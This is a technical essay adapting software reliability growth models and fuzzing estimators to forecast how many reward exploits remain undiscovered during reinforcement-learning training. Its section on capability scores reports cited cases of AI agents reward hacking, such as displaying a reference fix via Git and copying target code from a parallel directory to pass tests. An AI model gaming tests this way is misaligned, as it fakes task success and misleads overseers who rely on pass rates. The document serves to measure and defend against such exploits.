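A discovery record can't show whether the policy improved or the environment simply had more exploits, so every remedy relies on something beyond the record. Most of the models that software engineers have proposed keep Goel and Okumoto's form,

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−H(t))),

where *a* is still the expected total and H(t) is the per-exploit discovery rate added up from the start of testing to time *t*. In the original model that rate is a constant, *b*. The alternatives replace it with a rate that can change.

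| Model | Per-exploit discovery rate at time *t* | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Testing effort | r·w(t), where w(t) is the effort per unit of time | A log of effort |
| Delayed S-shaped | b²t/(1 + bt) | None |
| Inflection S-shaped | b/(1 + ψ exp(−bt)) | None |
| Change point | b₁ before time τ, b₂ after it | The date τ, or enough discoveries to estimate it |
| Capability covariate | b·exp(βx(t)) | A capability score x(t) |

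### Measuring effort instead of time

In a testing-effort model, H(t) is rW(t), where W(t) is the total effort so far and r is the rate of finding a given exploit per unit of effort. Shigeru Yamada and colleagues proposed models of this kind in the 1980s. They fitted one curve to the effort and another to the faults, because staff hours on a software project usually build up and then taper off. A training team can skip the first fit because its logs already contain the number of rollouts, tokens and commands. To make a forecast, the team also needs a plan for how much testing it will do next.

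Measuring testing effort corrects for a doubled batch or a pause in testing, but the analyst still has to choose the unit of effort. For the hypothetical log of 200 training steps and five discoveries, Goel and Okumoto's curve gives an estimate of 1.3 remaining exploits if the analyst counts effort in steps, 0.3 in rollouts and 0.1 in tokens. The corresponding forecasts for the next 50 steps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 new exploits. These forecasts differ little because all three are close to zero, but the estimates of remaining exploits vary more than tenfold.

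Effort models also assume that a unit of effort is equally productive throughout the run. A policy that learns to search a file system in fewer commands finds more exploits per command, but a log of effort does not record that improvement.

### Assuming that the tester learns

S-shaped models allow for a tester that improves, without any measurement of the improvement. Yamada, Mitsuru Ohba and Shunji Osaki published the *delayed S-shaped* model in 1983. They divided discovery into two stages, in which testers first observe a failure and then isolate the fault behind it. If each stage takes an exponentially distributed time with rate *b*, the expected number of faults isolated by time *t* is

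m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)exp(−bt)).

The per-fault rate starts at zero and climbs toward *b*. Ohba's *inflection S-shaped* model followed in 1984, for programs in which some faults are undetectable until testers remove others. Its curve is

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))/(1 + ψ exp(−bt)).

If a share *r* of the faults is detectable at the start, ψ equals (1 − r)/r. If a quarter are detectable, ψ is 3 and the per-fault rate eventually quadruples. If all are detectable, ψ is zero and the curve is the same as Goel and Okumoto's.

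Because these models use no extra data, the estimated total depends heavily on the assumed form of learning. The table shows the delayed S-shaped model applied to typical records from two earlier examples, both with 40 equally hard exploits and 10,000 rollouts of testing. The policy's discovery rates stay constant in one example and double every 5,000 rollouts in the other.

| Policy | Found | Remaining | Goel–Okumoto estimate of remaining | Delayed S-shaped estimate of remaining |
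|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Improving | 31 | 9 | About 490 | 10 |

Each model's estimated total is accurate for one policy and badly wrong for the other, and the record is little help in choosing between them. For the constant policy, Goel and Okumoto's model typically has about seven times the likelihood of the delayed S-shaped model, which is modest evidence for the right choice. For the improving policy, it typically has about five times the other model's likelihood, even though its estimate is too high by hundreds. The delayed S-shaped model's total is accurate for the improving policy only by coincidence. It fits that policy's record less well because it assumes the policy starts with no ability, when the policy was already finding exploits in its first rollouts.

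S-shaped models also assume that the tester's learning levels off. That may be reasonable for a test team getting to know a program, but a policy in training could still be improving when the run ends, and its next increase in capability may not resemble the last.

### Dating a change

Some changes in a training run are sudden and have known dates, such as a new stage of training, a longer limit on rollouts or a larger number of agents working together. A *change-point model* gives the policy one discovery rate before the date τ and another after it. After the change,

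m(t) = a(1 − exp(−b₁τ − b₂(t − τ))).

The number of undiscovered exploits is the same just before and just after τ, so any jump in discovery intensity at τ gives the ratio of b₂ to b₁. This works only if the change makes the policy faster at finding exploits it could already reach. If the change brings new exploits within reach, the model needs another term, a₂(1 − exp(−b₂(t − τ))), for the a₂ new ones.

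Later discoveries can show whether the policy became faster or more exploits became reachable. In the earlier threshold example, where 20 more exploits became reachable after step 1,000, a 34-fold increase in speed would explain the initial jump in discovery intensity equally well. But an average of 0.6 of the original 12 exploits remain, so a faster policy would soon run out, while the policy in the example finds about three more in the next 50 steps. The old fit predicts 0.08 discoveries in those 50 steps and puts the chance of two or more at about 1 in 300, so an analyst would quickly notice that something had changed.

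Estimating the new total takes longer than detecting the change. A hundred steps after the threshold, the policy has found about five new exploits. If the analyst starts a new record at the threshold and fits Goel and Okumoto's model to those five, the estimated total will be infinite about four times in ten. A change-point model is therefore better for detecting a change than for forecasting the new total, and it can't predict the next change.

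When the date of a change is unknown, the analyst can try every possible τ and keep the one that fits best. That makes false alarms more likely, because a short record of random gaps will usually have some point where the pace seems to shift. Taking dates from the training schedule avoids this problem, provided the list of dates also includes changes to the environment. For instance, *Maco-RL* removed the leaked solutions and isolated the protected test files. A slowdown that begins on the day of such a repair is weak evidence about the policy.

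### Adding a capability score

The most direct approach is to measure the policy's capability and include it in the model as a *covariate*, a variable added to explain changes in a rate. With a capability score x(t), the per-exploit discovery rate becomes b·exp(βx(t)). Medical statisticians use the same form to relate a patient's risk to age or blood pressure. A one-point rise in the score multiplies the rate by exp(β), so if β is 0.7, each point roughly doubles the rate.

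The score gives the timing of the improvement but not β, the strength of its effect. An analyst can in principle estimate β from a discovery record, but a larger β with a smaller total often fits almost as well as a smaller β with a larger total. In the earlier record of ten discoveries at a steady pace, a threefold rise in the discovery rate implies 5 exploits remaining, and a 1.5-fold rise implies 20. An analyst who knows only that the rise was between 1.5-fold and threefold can't narrow the estimate beyond 5 to 20.

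It is therefore better to estimate β separately. A team could plant several exploits in a copy of the environment and measure how quickly successive checkpoints find them. The estimate would apply to natural exploits only if capability helps equally in finding planted and natural exploits. Measurements made for particular exploits before training, like the exposures in Lyu and colleagues' study, are useful covariates for known exploits but are unavailable for undiscovered ones.

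The score must not be based on exploit discoveries in the environment under study. If the score were the number of exploits found in the last 1,000 rollouts, for example, a burst of discoveries would raise it, and the model would then attribute the burst to higher capability. This reasoning is circular, and the total number of exploits would be as uncertain as before.

Task scores have a less obvious version of the same fault, because a policy can raise its score by exploiting the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* investigates agents that recover the reference solution from the environment instead of working out a fix. Such an agent still passes the tests. Using a separate benchmark doesn't necessarily help, since *Maco-RL* found the same behavior in evaluations on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. On a SWE-bench task based on Django, a web framework, the model used a Git command to display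 the official fix and then edited the function to match. On a FeatureBench task, it recovered the target code from a parallel directory and then dealt with the import errors.

An inflated pass rate makes an environment appear to have fewer remaining exploits than it does. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40 to 60 percent during the steady record of ten discoveries, and the analyst assumes that the discovery rate per remaining exploit rises in proportion. The 1.5-fold rise implies that 20 exploits remain. If copied solutions account for 15 of the 20 percentage points, the pass rate without them rose only from 40 to 45 percent, and the same calculation implies that 80 exploits remain.

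Subtracting the known exploit uses from the score only partly corrects it, because uses the monitor missed still count as successes. A better score would come from tasks whose answers the policy can't access and whose grading people have checked by hand. Those tasks should also require the skills that matter for exploits. A mathematics score, for example, might be a poor measure of whether a policy can find a package cache.

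Even a perfect capability score would not measure the policy's tendency to cheat. If capability helps more with some types of exploit than with others, the analyst could estimate a separate β for each type, but would then have to guess how the undiscovered exploits are divided among the types.

### Testing frozen checkpoints

Freezing the policy makes the tester stationary, so the analyst doesn't have to model how it changes. The team saves checkpoints at intervals, for example every 500 steps, and keeps a fixed copy of the environment, including the verifier, the shared code, the installed packages and any web pages that agents can visit. The team then runs each checkpoint on this copy for the same number of rollouts, with the same sampling settings, no weight updates and no memory carried between rollouts. Auditors apply the same detector and grouping rule to all the logs, and an analyst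 fits one discovery curve per checkpoint.

Logging tokens and commands as well lets the analyst allow for later checkpoints that write longer rollouts.

Testing two checkpoints on two versions of the environment separates a change in the policy from a change in the environment. This table shows hypothetical counts of distinct exploits found in equal amounts of testing.

| | Original environment | Repaired environment |
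|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from step 500 | 12 | 5 |
| Checkpoint from step 1,500 | 20 | 12 |

The training log would contain only two of these four combinations, the early policy in the original environment and the later policy in the repaired one. Both give 12 exploits, so from the log alone it would look as if nothing had changed. The other two tests show that the later policy finds seven or eight more exploits than the early one in either version of the environment, and that the repairs removed about as many as the policy's improvement added.

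With 10,000 rollouts, a checkpoint has a 95 percent chance of finding any given exploit that it uses in at least 0.03 percent of rollouts. Five checkpoints would need 50,000 rollouts for one environment, and 100 environments would need 5 million, about a twentieth of the rollouts in Reflection AI's Beam run. A team could run fewer rollouts by testing only a sample of environments, particularly those with the most exploits found so far.

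A policy in training might learn an exploit in stages, with each partial success making the next more likely, but a frozen checkpoint would have to produce the whole exploit in one attempt. A checkpoint that already uses one exploit in most of its rollouts will rarely try anything else. The team can close that exploit in the fixed copy, as long as it then retests every checkpoint on the new version.

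More fundamentally, the tests cover only checkpoints that already exist. In the threshold example, checkpoints from steps 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 would all produce the same curve, apart from chance, with a total of 12 exploits. An analyst who extended that trend would forecast 12 at step 1,500, when 32 exploits are reachable. Steady growth across five checkpoints would be more informative than a single curve, but an analyst who extended it to a sixth would still have to assume that no threshold lies between the fifth and sixth.

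### Counting exploits as species

Fuzzing is the best-studied case of an automated tester that adapts to its own discoveries. *STADS* treats fuzzing as an ecological survey, in which each generated input is like a caught animal and each distinct behavior of the program, such as a path through its code, is a species. Ecologists use the rare species they have seen to estimate how many they have missed, without assuming that all species are equally common.

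The central quantity is the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. The Good–Turing estimator gives it as

f₁/n,

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f₁* is the number of species seen exactly once. As with repeat uses of exploits, many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. *STADS* illustrates this with a fuzzer called AFL and an image library, libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which implies one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about every minute and a half. After 24 hours the number was down to 95, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

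For a frozen checkpoint, the inputs are rollouts and the species are exploits. In the earlier environment with 20 easy and 20 hard exploits, a checkpoint would on average have used 4.6 exploits exactly once after 10,000 rollouts. From that count, the estimator gives 0.46 new exploits per 1,000 rollouts, which is the true rate, while Goel and Okumoto's fit gave 0.36. The estimate matches because, for rare events, the expected value of f₁/n is almost exactly the discovery intensity, whatever the mix of rates. But a count that averages 4.6 typically varies by about 2, so the estimate from any one record could easily be off by half.

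The total is as hard to estimate as before. The common Chao1 estimator adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of species found, where *f₁* and *f₂* are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the same example it gives 24.6 exploits, but there are 40. *STADS* also has a formula for future discoveries, which Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, presents as a way to weigh the benefit of further testing against its cost. For the next 10,000 rollouts the formula forecasts 2.2 new exploits, closer to the true average of 2.9 than Goel and Okumoto's 1.1. Over the next 90,000 it forecasts only 2.7, but the true average is 13. Ecologists normally advise against forecasting beyond twice the size of the sample.

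Böhme adds that such estimates cover only the errors that the testers' tools can detect. An estimate for exploits would likewise leave out any type that the monitor always misses.

### When the fuzzer adapts

These formulas assume that the chance of finding each species stays fixed. That holds for a *blackbox* fuzzer, which doesn't use the results of its earlier inputs. A greybox fuzzer's chances change each time it saves an input, called a *seed*, to vary later. Böhme and colleagues measure the resulting adaptive bias as the difference in discovery probability between two campaigns of equal length from the same starting inputs, one that saves new seeds and one that doesn't. The equivalent for a policy would be to run a frozen copy for as many rollouts as the policy in training and compare how many new exploits each finds.

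Adaptation can make a campaign look finished when it isn't. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, then surged. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. In a related test, AFL had executed 70.5 percent of the library's statements after 10 minutes. The formula forecast 71.7 percent at 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3 percent. Most of the other forecasts in that test were within one percentage point.

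This is why, as Böhme and colleagues found, blackbox estimators understate the risk from greybox fuzzers. The error is clearest for rare species, where f₁/n is roughly the average discovery rate over the whole campaign, but the tester needs the current rate. If a campaign found rare species at a rate of 1 per million inputs for its first nine tenths and 10 per million for its last tenth, the estimate would be 1.9 per million, about a fifth of the current rate. The same error would occur for a policy that had recently become better at finding exploits.

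They proposed two kinds of replacement:

- The *Reset* estimator counts only species seen exactly once since the fuzzer last added a seed, or since it added one of the last few. Before that point, the fuzzer was effectively a different tester.
- The *Mean Local* estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them, weighting each by the chance that the fuzzer will choose that seed next. Apart from special cases for seeds with little data, the formula is Σ qₛf₁,ₛ/nₛ, where *qₛ* is that chance, *nₛ* is the number of inputs made from seed *s*, and *f₁,ₛ* is the number of species seen once among them.

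Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested the Reset and Mean Local estimates in 24-hour campaigns on eight programs, with 20 repetitions each. The Reset estimate was too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program, and by a factor of about 2,600 on average. This may be partly because its formula counts species from only the latest period but divides by all the inputs since the start. The Mean Local estimate was too high by a factor of about 70 on average. A seed that the fuzzer has just added and not yet used gets a default estimate of one half, and a few such seeds can dominate the average.

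Overestimating the risk is the safer error, but an estimate 70 times too high could keep a team testing long after it had reached its goal. Lee and Böhme reduced the error by accounting for species that appear together. One input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, and the Good–Turing estimator counts every piece. In their example, 1,021 pieces of code have appeared exactly once after 100 inputs, which gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Only three inputs reached any of those pieces, so counting inputs instead gives 0.03. With this change, the average error of the Mean Local estimate fell from a factor of 70 to about 33. The improvement varied widely between programs, with the error falling from a factor of 28 to 2.3 for the database program Sqlite3 but staying at about 600 for the compression library Zlib.

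The change helped more consistently with blackbox fuzzers. When fuzzing the font library Freetype2, the discovery probability fell to 1 in 10,000 after 93 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 92 minutes, and the Good–Turing estimate after 355. An analyst should make the same correction for chained exploits. If one rollout uses two new flaws together, it should count only once toward the probability that the next rollout reveals something new.

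These tests counted pieces of code as species, and pieces of code are far more common than bugs. On four programs with known bugs, the new estimator still overstated the chance of finding a bug by average factors of roughly 40 to 350. Researchers accept this because most campaigns find too few bugs to support an estimate. Exploits may be equally scarce in a single environment. An analyst could then count something more common, such as the distinct files that rollouts open, but would get only a loose upper limit on the chance of finding an exploit.

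### Forecasts and open tests

Forecasts of future discovery have done better than estimates of current risk. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes short stretches of a greybox campaign, during which the fuzzer changes little, and shuffles the observations within each stretch. The shuffled data resemble data from a blackbox campaign, so the standard formula applies. The paper then plots the estimated discovery rate against time on log-log axes and extends the line that best fits the later points.

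Lee and Böhme, in *When Should We Stop Testing?*, tested the new method on 30 week-long campaigns for each of five programs. On four of them, its error was at least ten times smaller than that of the standard ecological formula, which nearly always forecast too few discoveries. On the fifth, a tool for reading executable files, the two methods mostly did about equally well. The average error for each program ranged from a factor of 1.17 to 7 with the new method and from 1.6 to 800 with the standard formula. The new method needs a fairly long record. For Freetype2, it was slightly less accurate than the standard formula in some forecasts made from the first 50 hours.

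A straight line on logarithmic scales means the rate of discovery falls as a power of testing time, as it does late in a run under Musa and Okumoto's model. The fuzzing data therefore support a slow decline rather than an exponential one, at least for code coverage over a week.

Estimates of the total are still in doubt. Other researchers have suggested that adaptive bias becomes negligible once the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, so a total estimated at that point would be reliable. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), but no results. They will compare greybox and blackbox fuzzers on real programs, and will also use artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code, which serve the same purpose as planted exploits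 in a training environment. Even if the rule holds, it would be hard to apply to exploits because the counts are so small. In the example with easy and hard exploits, the expected counts after 10,000 rollouts are 4.6 exploits seen once and 3.9 seen twice. The actual counts could easily be equal by chance while 18 exploits remained undiscovered.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check estimates for programs whose true maximum coverage is unknown. The analyst groups the inputs into larger or smaller batches and repeats the estimate, which in theory should stay the same. A team could do this with existing rollouts from a frozen checkpoint, without generating more. A large change would be a reason to distrust the estimate, though a stable estimate could still be wrong.

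### Where a policy differs from a fuzzer

*STADS* explains that a greybox fuzzer adapts less and less as discovery slows, because it changes only when it adds a seed, and it adds a seed only when it discovers something. Each new seed also receives a smaller share of the fuzzer's attempts because the collection of seeds has grown. But Attanayake and colleagues warn that even a fuzzer's adaptive bias might level off or rise again during a campaign.

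Unlike a fuzzer, a policy in training changes whenever training updates its weights, even if it has found no new exploit. It could go thousands of steps without finding one while honest work teaches it skills that later make new exploits possible. A long period without new exploits is therefore good evidence that a fuzzer has nearly stopped adapting, but not that a policy has.

The estimators for greybox fuzzing also depend on information that training doesn't provide. The Mean Local estimator needs a list of seeds and the chance that the fuzzer will choose each one. A policy's experience is spread across its weights, with no separate parts to estimate. The Reset estimator needs enough testing between changes. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the policy changed after every 256 responses, too few to measure an exploit that it uses once in 10,000 responses. Pooling responses from many updates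 would give a larger sample, but the policy would have changed between updates.

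## Checking a forecast against later discoveries

Growth models can give very different forecasts from the same discovery record, and the model that fits the record best doesn't necessarily forecast best. In the earlier example with 40 exploits, the finite models and Musa and Okumoto's model agree closely over the first 10,000 rollouts but forecast totals of 40 and 73 exploits by 100,000 rollouts. *Applying Software Security Growth Model to Web Browser Software* fits three models to the vulnerabilities found in a version of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google's Chrome. Goel and Okumoto's model and the inflection S-shaped model both score 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, but they estimate totals of about 2,737 and 1,168 vulnerabilities. The delayed S-shaped model scores 0.975 and estimates 225. The best release times calculated from the three fits, in the same order,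 are 5,637, 1,639 and 167 days.

A running total of discoveries can only rise, so almost any smooth rising curve with two or three adjustable parameters will pass close to it. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) notes that researchers in the 1970s judged each new model by how closely it matched a small set of data. There are now more than a hundred growth models, according to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*. With that many to try, some will fit any given record well by chance.

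### Scoring forecasts one at a time

*One-step-ahead prediction* is a fairer test. The analyst fits a model to the first few gaps between discoveries, forecasts the next gap, and compares the forecast with the actual gap. The analyst then adds that gap to the record, refits the model and repeats. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, proposed choosing a model for each project in this way instead of seeking one that is best for all projects. Abdel-Ghaly's thesis, *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models* (1986), describes the tests in detail. These tests assess the formula, the estimation method and the forecast calculation together, since a fault in any of them can ruin a prediction.

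Each forecast is a probability distribution for the length of the next gap between discoveries. Let *u* be the probability that the forecast gave to a gap no longer than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are accurate, the values of *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1. A *u-plot* shows the share of values below each level, and its curve should follow the diagonal. Too many small values mean that discoveries come sooner than forecast, so the forecasts are too optimistic, while too many large values mean that the forecasts are too pessimistic. The largest vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal measures the bias.

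Early pessimism and late optimism can cancel out in a u-plot, so Abdel-Ghaly also used a *y-plot*, which keeps the values in order. It converts each *u* to −ln(1 − u), keeps a running total as testing proceeds and divides each total by the final one. If the errors don't change over time, the plot rises steadily.

The *prequential likelihood* of a model is the product of the probability densities its forecasts gave to the gaps that occurred. The analyst makes each forecast before its outcome is known, so fitting past data closely does not in itself raise a flexible model's score. The ratio of two models' scores shows which one forecast better. The score penalizes bias and also unwarranted jumps between forecasts, which a u-plot can miss. Miller demonstrated this weakness of the u-plot with a deliberately crude predictor that set the expected gap equal to the last gap or to the average of the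 last two. On one of Musa's records, it passed both the u-plot and the y-plot. Jelinski and Moranda's model failed the u-plot on the same record, but its prequential likelihood was about six million times higher than that of the two-gap version.

### A short example

The earlier record of eight discoveries had gaps of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 5 thousand rollouts. Suppose a ninth discovery follows after another 4,000. The table shows scores for two forecasts of each of the last five gaps. For the first, the analyst refits Jelinski and Moranda's model by maximum likelihood before each gap. The second is a baseline with a mean equal to the average of the previous three gaps. Gaps and means are in thousands of rollouts.

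| Discovery | Actual gap | J–M mean | J–M *u* | J–M density | Baseline mean | Baseline *u* | Baseline density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6.3 | 0.38 | 0.099 | 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.55 | 0.090 | 2.7 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| 7 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.63 | 0.061 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 5 | 12.1 | 0.34 | 0.055 | 4.3 | 0.68 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 4 | 14.5 | 0.24 | 0.052 | 5.0 | 0.55 | 0.090 |

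All five baseline values of *u* are above one half, which would happen one time in 32 if the forecasts were accurate. The baseline is too pessimistic because it lags behind the slowdown in discovery. Even so, its prequential likelihood is about twice that of Jelinski and Moranda's model, which did badly on the last two gaps because it estimated that only one exploit remained. A factor of two is weak evidence, and if the baseline kept gaining at the same rate, the ratio would take about 20 forecasts to reach 20. Few environments will have that many discoveries.

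### Recalibration

An analyst can use a model's past errors to correct its next forecast. If a model has repeatedly given a 50 percent chance that the next exploit would appear by a certain time, but exploits appeared by then in only 20 percent of cases, the analyst treats its next 50 percent forecast as 20 percent. If F(t) is the model's forecast probability of a discovery by time *t*, the recalibrated forecast is G(F(t)), where G is the u-plot of the earlier forecasts, usually smoothed. Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell described the method in a 1990 paper, and Littlewood (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, still considers it "particularly neat".

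Recalibration needs a reasonable number of past forecasts. With only the five in the example, the baseline's G would be zero at one half, so the first half of every later forecast would get zero probability. Recalibration also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. For Jelinski and Moranda's model on Musa's record, 24 of the 55 values of *u* up to about the 90th failure were above one half, but only 10 of the 46 after that were. A correction learned from the first group would have been far too small for the second. A policy that becomes more capable could cause the same problem.

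### How the models have done on software failures

Abdel-Ghaly compared ten models on 18 records of times between failures. The table gives results for four of the models on the three records that the thesis analyzes most fully. Each number is the prequential likelihood of the best of the ten models divided by that of the listed model.

| Model | Musa's project (136 failures) | System B10 (86 failures) | British Aerospace (207 failures) |
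|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | 7,300 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 1,300 | 4,900 | 1.8 |
| Littlewood | Best | Best | 1.7 |
| Littlewood–Verrall | 33 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Littlewood and Verrall's model treats the failure rate after each repair as random. The largest factors build up over many forecasts. The factor of 7,300, for example, comes from an average disadvantage of about 9 percent on each of 101 forecasts. The figures for Littlewood's model on the last two records are less certain because the search for the best fit sometimes ended abnormally.

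Goel and Okumoto's model was too optimistic on Musa's project and too pessimistic on System B10, so no fixed correction would work for both. On the British Aerospace record, nearly all the models did well. Abdel-Ghaly concluded that no model could be trusted to always outperform the others. But on most of the 18 records, models that give every fault the same discovery rate did worse than those that let the rates differ.

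Early performance was also a poor guide to later performance. On Musa's project, Jelinski and Moranda's model was ahead of Littlewood and Verrall's by a factor of 6.5 after 95 failures, but behind by a factor of more than 500 after 115. Its estimates of the total number of failures had been poor from the start. After 40 failures, it estimated a total of 55, but 96 more followed.

Forecasts can go wrong because testing conditions change. Littlewood and Sofer found that another of Musa's programs became more reliable over the whole record but showed no significant improvement within either half. The most likely explanation is a sudden improvement in the middle, although Musa could not recall a cause. A training log should make such a jump easier to explain if the team records every repair and settings change.

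More recent findings are largely similar. *Software Reliability for Agile Testing* (Van Driel, Bikker and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier attempt to fit Goel and Okumoto's model to software for connected lighting failed to converge in most cases. It also cites a comparison of eight models on eleven large projects, in which classifying the expected shape of the curve beforehand improved the predictions. Littlewood thinks that decades of new models have improved accuracy only very slightly and that published data remain scarce.

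### How they have done on vulnerabilities

Security vulnerabilities are a closer match to exploits because the people searching for them are trying to break the software. Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, applied seven growth models to 54 months of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2. Three models were acceptably accurate, but only after Ozment removed vulnerabilities whose discovery depended on others. Musa's logarithmic model then made the best one-step-ahead predictions. In a later paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticizes most work in the field for assuming that discoveries are independent.

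*A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) is the largest test of longer forecasts. Nguyen and Massacci fitted eight models to monthly counts for 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari, starting six months after each release. They then extended each fitted curve by up to 24 months and used a statistical test to compare it with the actual counts. A good match scored one point, and an inconclusive result scored half a point. They considered a model adequate if its average score was more than half a point.

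| Age of the browser release | Best model | How far ahead it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | Straight line | 3 to 6 months, doubtful at 12 |
| 12 to 36 months | Logistic (S-shaped) curve | Up to 12 months |
| Over 36 months | None reliably adequate | |

No model gave adequate forecasts 24 months ahead. During a release's first year, the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models, which have other names in the study, were at best adequate for three-month forecasts. The best forecast during that year was that vulnerabilities would keep arriving at the same pace.

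These ratings are approximate. The test treats monthly running totals as independent, although each total includes all the earlier ones. The study also used calendar time, so the S-shape could reflect changes in how many people were searching. Vulnerabilities were also hard to count, since one Firefox flaw appeared as one entry in Mozilla's advisories but as three in each of two other databases. The same models might do better on exploits with a well-chosen testing clock, but a policy, unlike vulnerability researchers, changes in response to reward.

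### A test for reward exploits

A researcher could run the same kind of test on reward exploits. It would need several training runs in each of many unchanging environments. Auditors would build each discovery record from the first rewarded use of each exploit, applying the same final detector and grouping rule to every record. Before looking at the records, the researcher would choose a few growth models, a testing clock and the forecast points, such as 20, 40 and 60 percent of the way through each run.

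At each of these points, the researcher would fit the models to the record so far and forecast the time of the next new exploit, the number of new exploits in the next tenth of the run and the number by the end. The detector can use the whole log to date exploits, but the researcher must fit the models only to discoveries made before the forecast. If a model includes a capability score, it must use a forecast of that score, not the score the policy later achieved.

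A suitable score for forecasts of either times or counts is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. If the run ends before the next discovery, the outcome to score is that the gap lasted at least until the end of the run. For counts, van Driel and colleagues derive the forecast from Jelinski and Moranda's model. If *r* exploits remain and each has discovery rate *b*, the number found in the next interval of length *d* has a binomial distribution with *r* trials and success probability 1 − exp(−*bd*).

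Forecasts from a single best estimate can fail completely under this score. Fitting Jelinski and Moranda's model to the original record of eight discoveries gives an estimate of one remaining exploit, so the forecast gives zero probability to finding two more. That outcome would disqualify the model, however well it did elsewhere. The researcher should therefore average the forecast over all plausible totals, as a Bayesian fit does. An infinite estimate causes less trouble, because the forecast is then that discoveries will continue at the average pace of the whole record.

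The models should have to beat some simple baselines:

- The recent rate continues.
- No more exploits appear, apart from a small allowance for surprises.
- The next doubling of testing time brings as many new exploits as the last one did.
- Discovery follows the average curve from other environments.

Comparison with the last baseline would show whether fitting a model to the environment's own record improves on a forecast based only on other environments. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should test on environments whose data were not used in the average curve or any priors.

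Runs that differ only in their random seed face the same exploits, so comparing them shows how much chance affects the forecasts. The comparison also provides a partial check on the estimated total number of exploits. If nine other runs find 14 exploits that the first run missed, at least 14 remained undiscovered after the first run, and an estimate that only two remained was wrong. Testing whether a forecasting method works generally requires more environments.

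The closer two forecasts are, the more environments are needed to tell which is better. Suppose a model correctly forecasts an average of two new exploits per environment. If a baseline forecasts four, about ten independent environments would typically give the model a lead of two standard errors. If the baseline forecasts 2.5, it would take about 140. These figures assume Poisson-distributed counts. More environments would be needed if they share code or if the same tricks work in several of them.

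### Holding out later checkpoints

Later discoveries in the same run come from a changed policy, so a forecast could fail because the curve was wrong or because the policy improved. To separate these causes, the researcher can freeze an early checkpoint, fit the models to its first 10,000 rollouts and forecast the new exploits in its next 10,000. The researcher can then compare the same forecast with the results of 10,000 rollouts from a later checkpoint, counting only exploits that the early checkpoint hadn't found in its first 10,000.

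In the earlier example where 20 more exploits become reachable after step 1,000, a correct fit at that step predicts 0.6 further discoveries. That forecast would be accurate for the step-1,000 checkpoint however long the test ran, but very inaccurate for a checkpoint from step 1,500. The error would come from assuming a stationary tester, not from the curve. If the forecast also failed for the early checkpoint, unequal or linked exploits would be a more likely cause.

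### Existing data

No public dataset appears to have everything the test needs, though several could serve for part of it.

| Data | What it could test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Wrench trajectories | Forecasts for attackers that don't learn | Training, and more than about 22 trials per task |
| SimHack's runs | How first use relates to later spread | More than one loophole per environment |
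| Lyu and colleagues' runs | Forecasts for 14 known patterns, if the logs show first rewarded uses | Exploits that the policy found without planting |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Estimates of a known total | Natural exploits and a training record |
| Avalon-M1 | Discovery in a large, varied run | The date of each discovery |
| Musa's failure records | Whether the scoring software works | Exploits, and a tester that learns from reward |

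The Terminal Wrench trials are probably the best place to start. If an agent carries nothing over between trials, their order is arbitrary, so a researcher could shuffle them to produce many discovery curves, but these wouldn't be independent evidence because they reuse the same trials. A complete test would require a team to publish the time of each exploit's first rewarded use, the repair dates, the amount of testing and some saved checkpoints.

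### What would count for or against the method

The clearest evidence for using a growth model would be that it beat every baseline on new environments, at the forecast lengths a team would use. Its u-plot should also stay close to the diagonal, because a model can outperform the baselines and still be biased. If it still beat them on later checkpoints, a team could reasonably use it to plan repairs during a run.

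If a growth model forecasts less accurately than the "recent rate continues" baseline, that would be a strong reason not to use it, since the baseline takes almost no work to compute. Another strong reason would be if the model often estimated that no exploits remained in environments where other runs then found several. A model might also beat the baseline over the next tenth of the run but do worse over the rest. A team could then use it to schedule the next audit but not to decide when to stop auditing. If the most accurate model changed from one group of environments to another, as it did across Abdel-Ghaly's records, the team would have to choose a model for each group from its past forecasts and check that choice on later discoveries.
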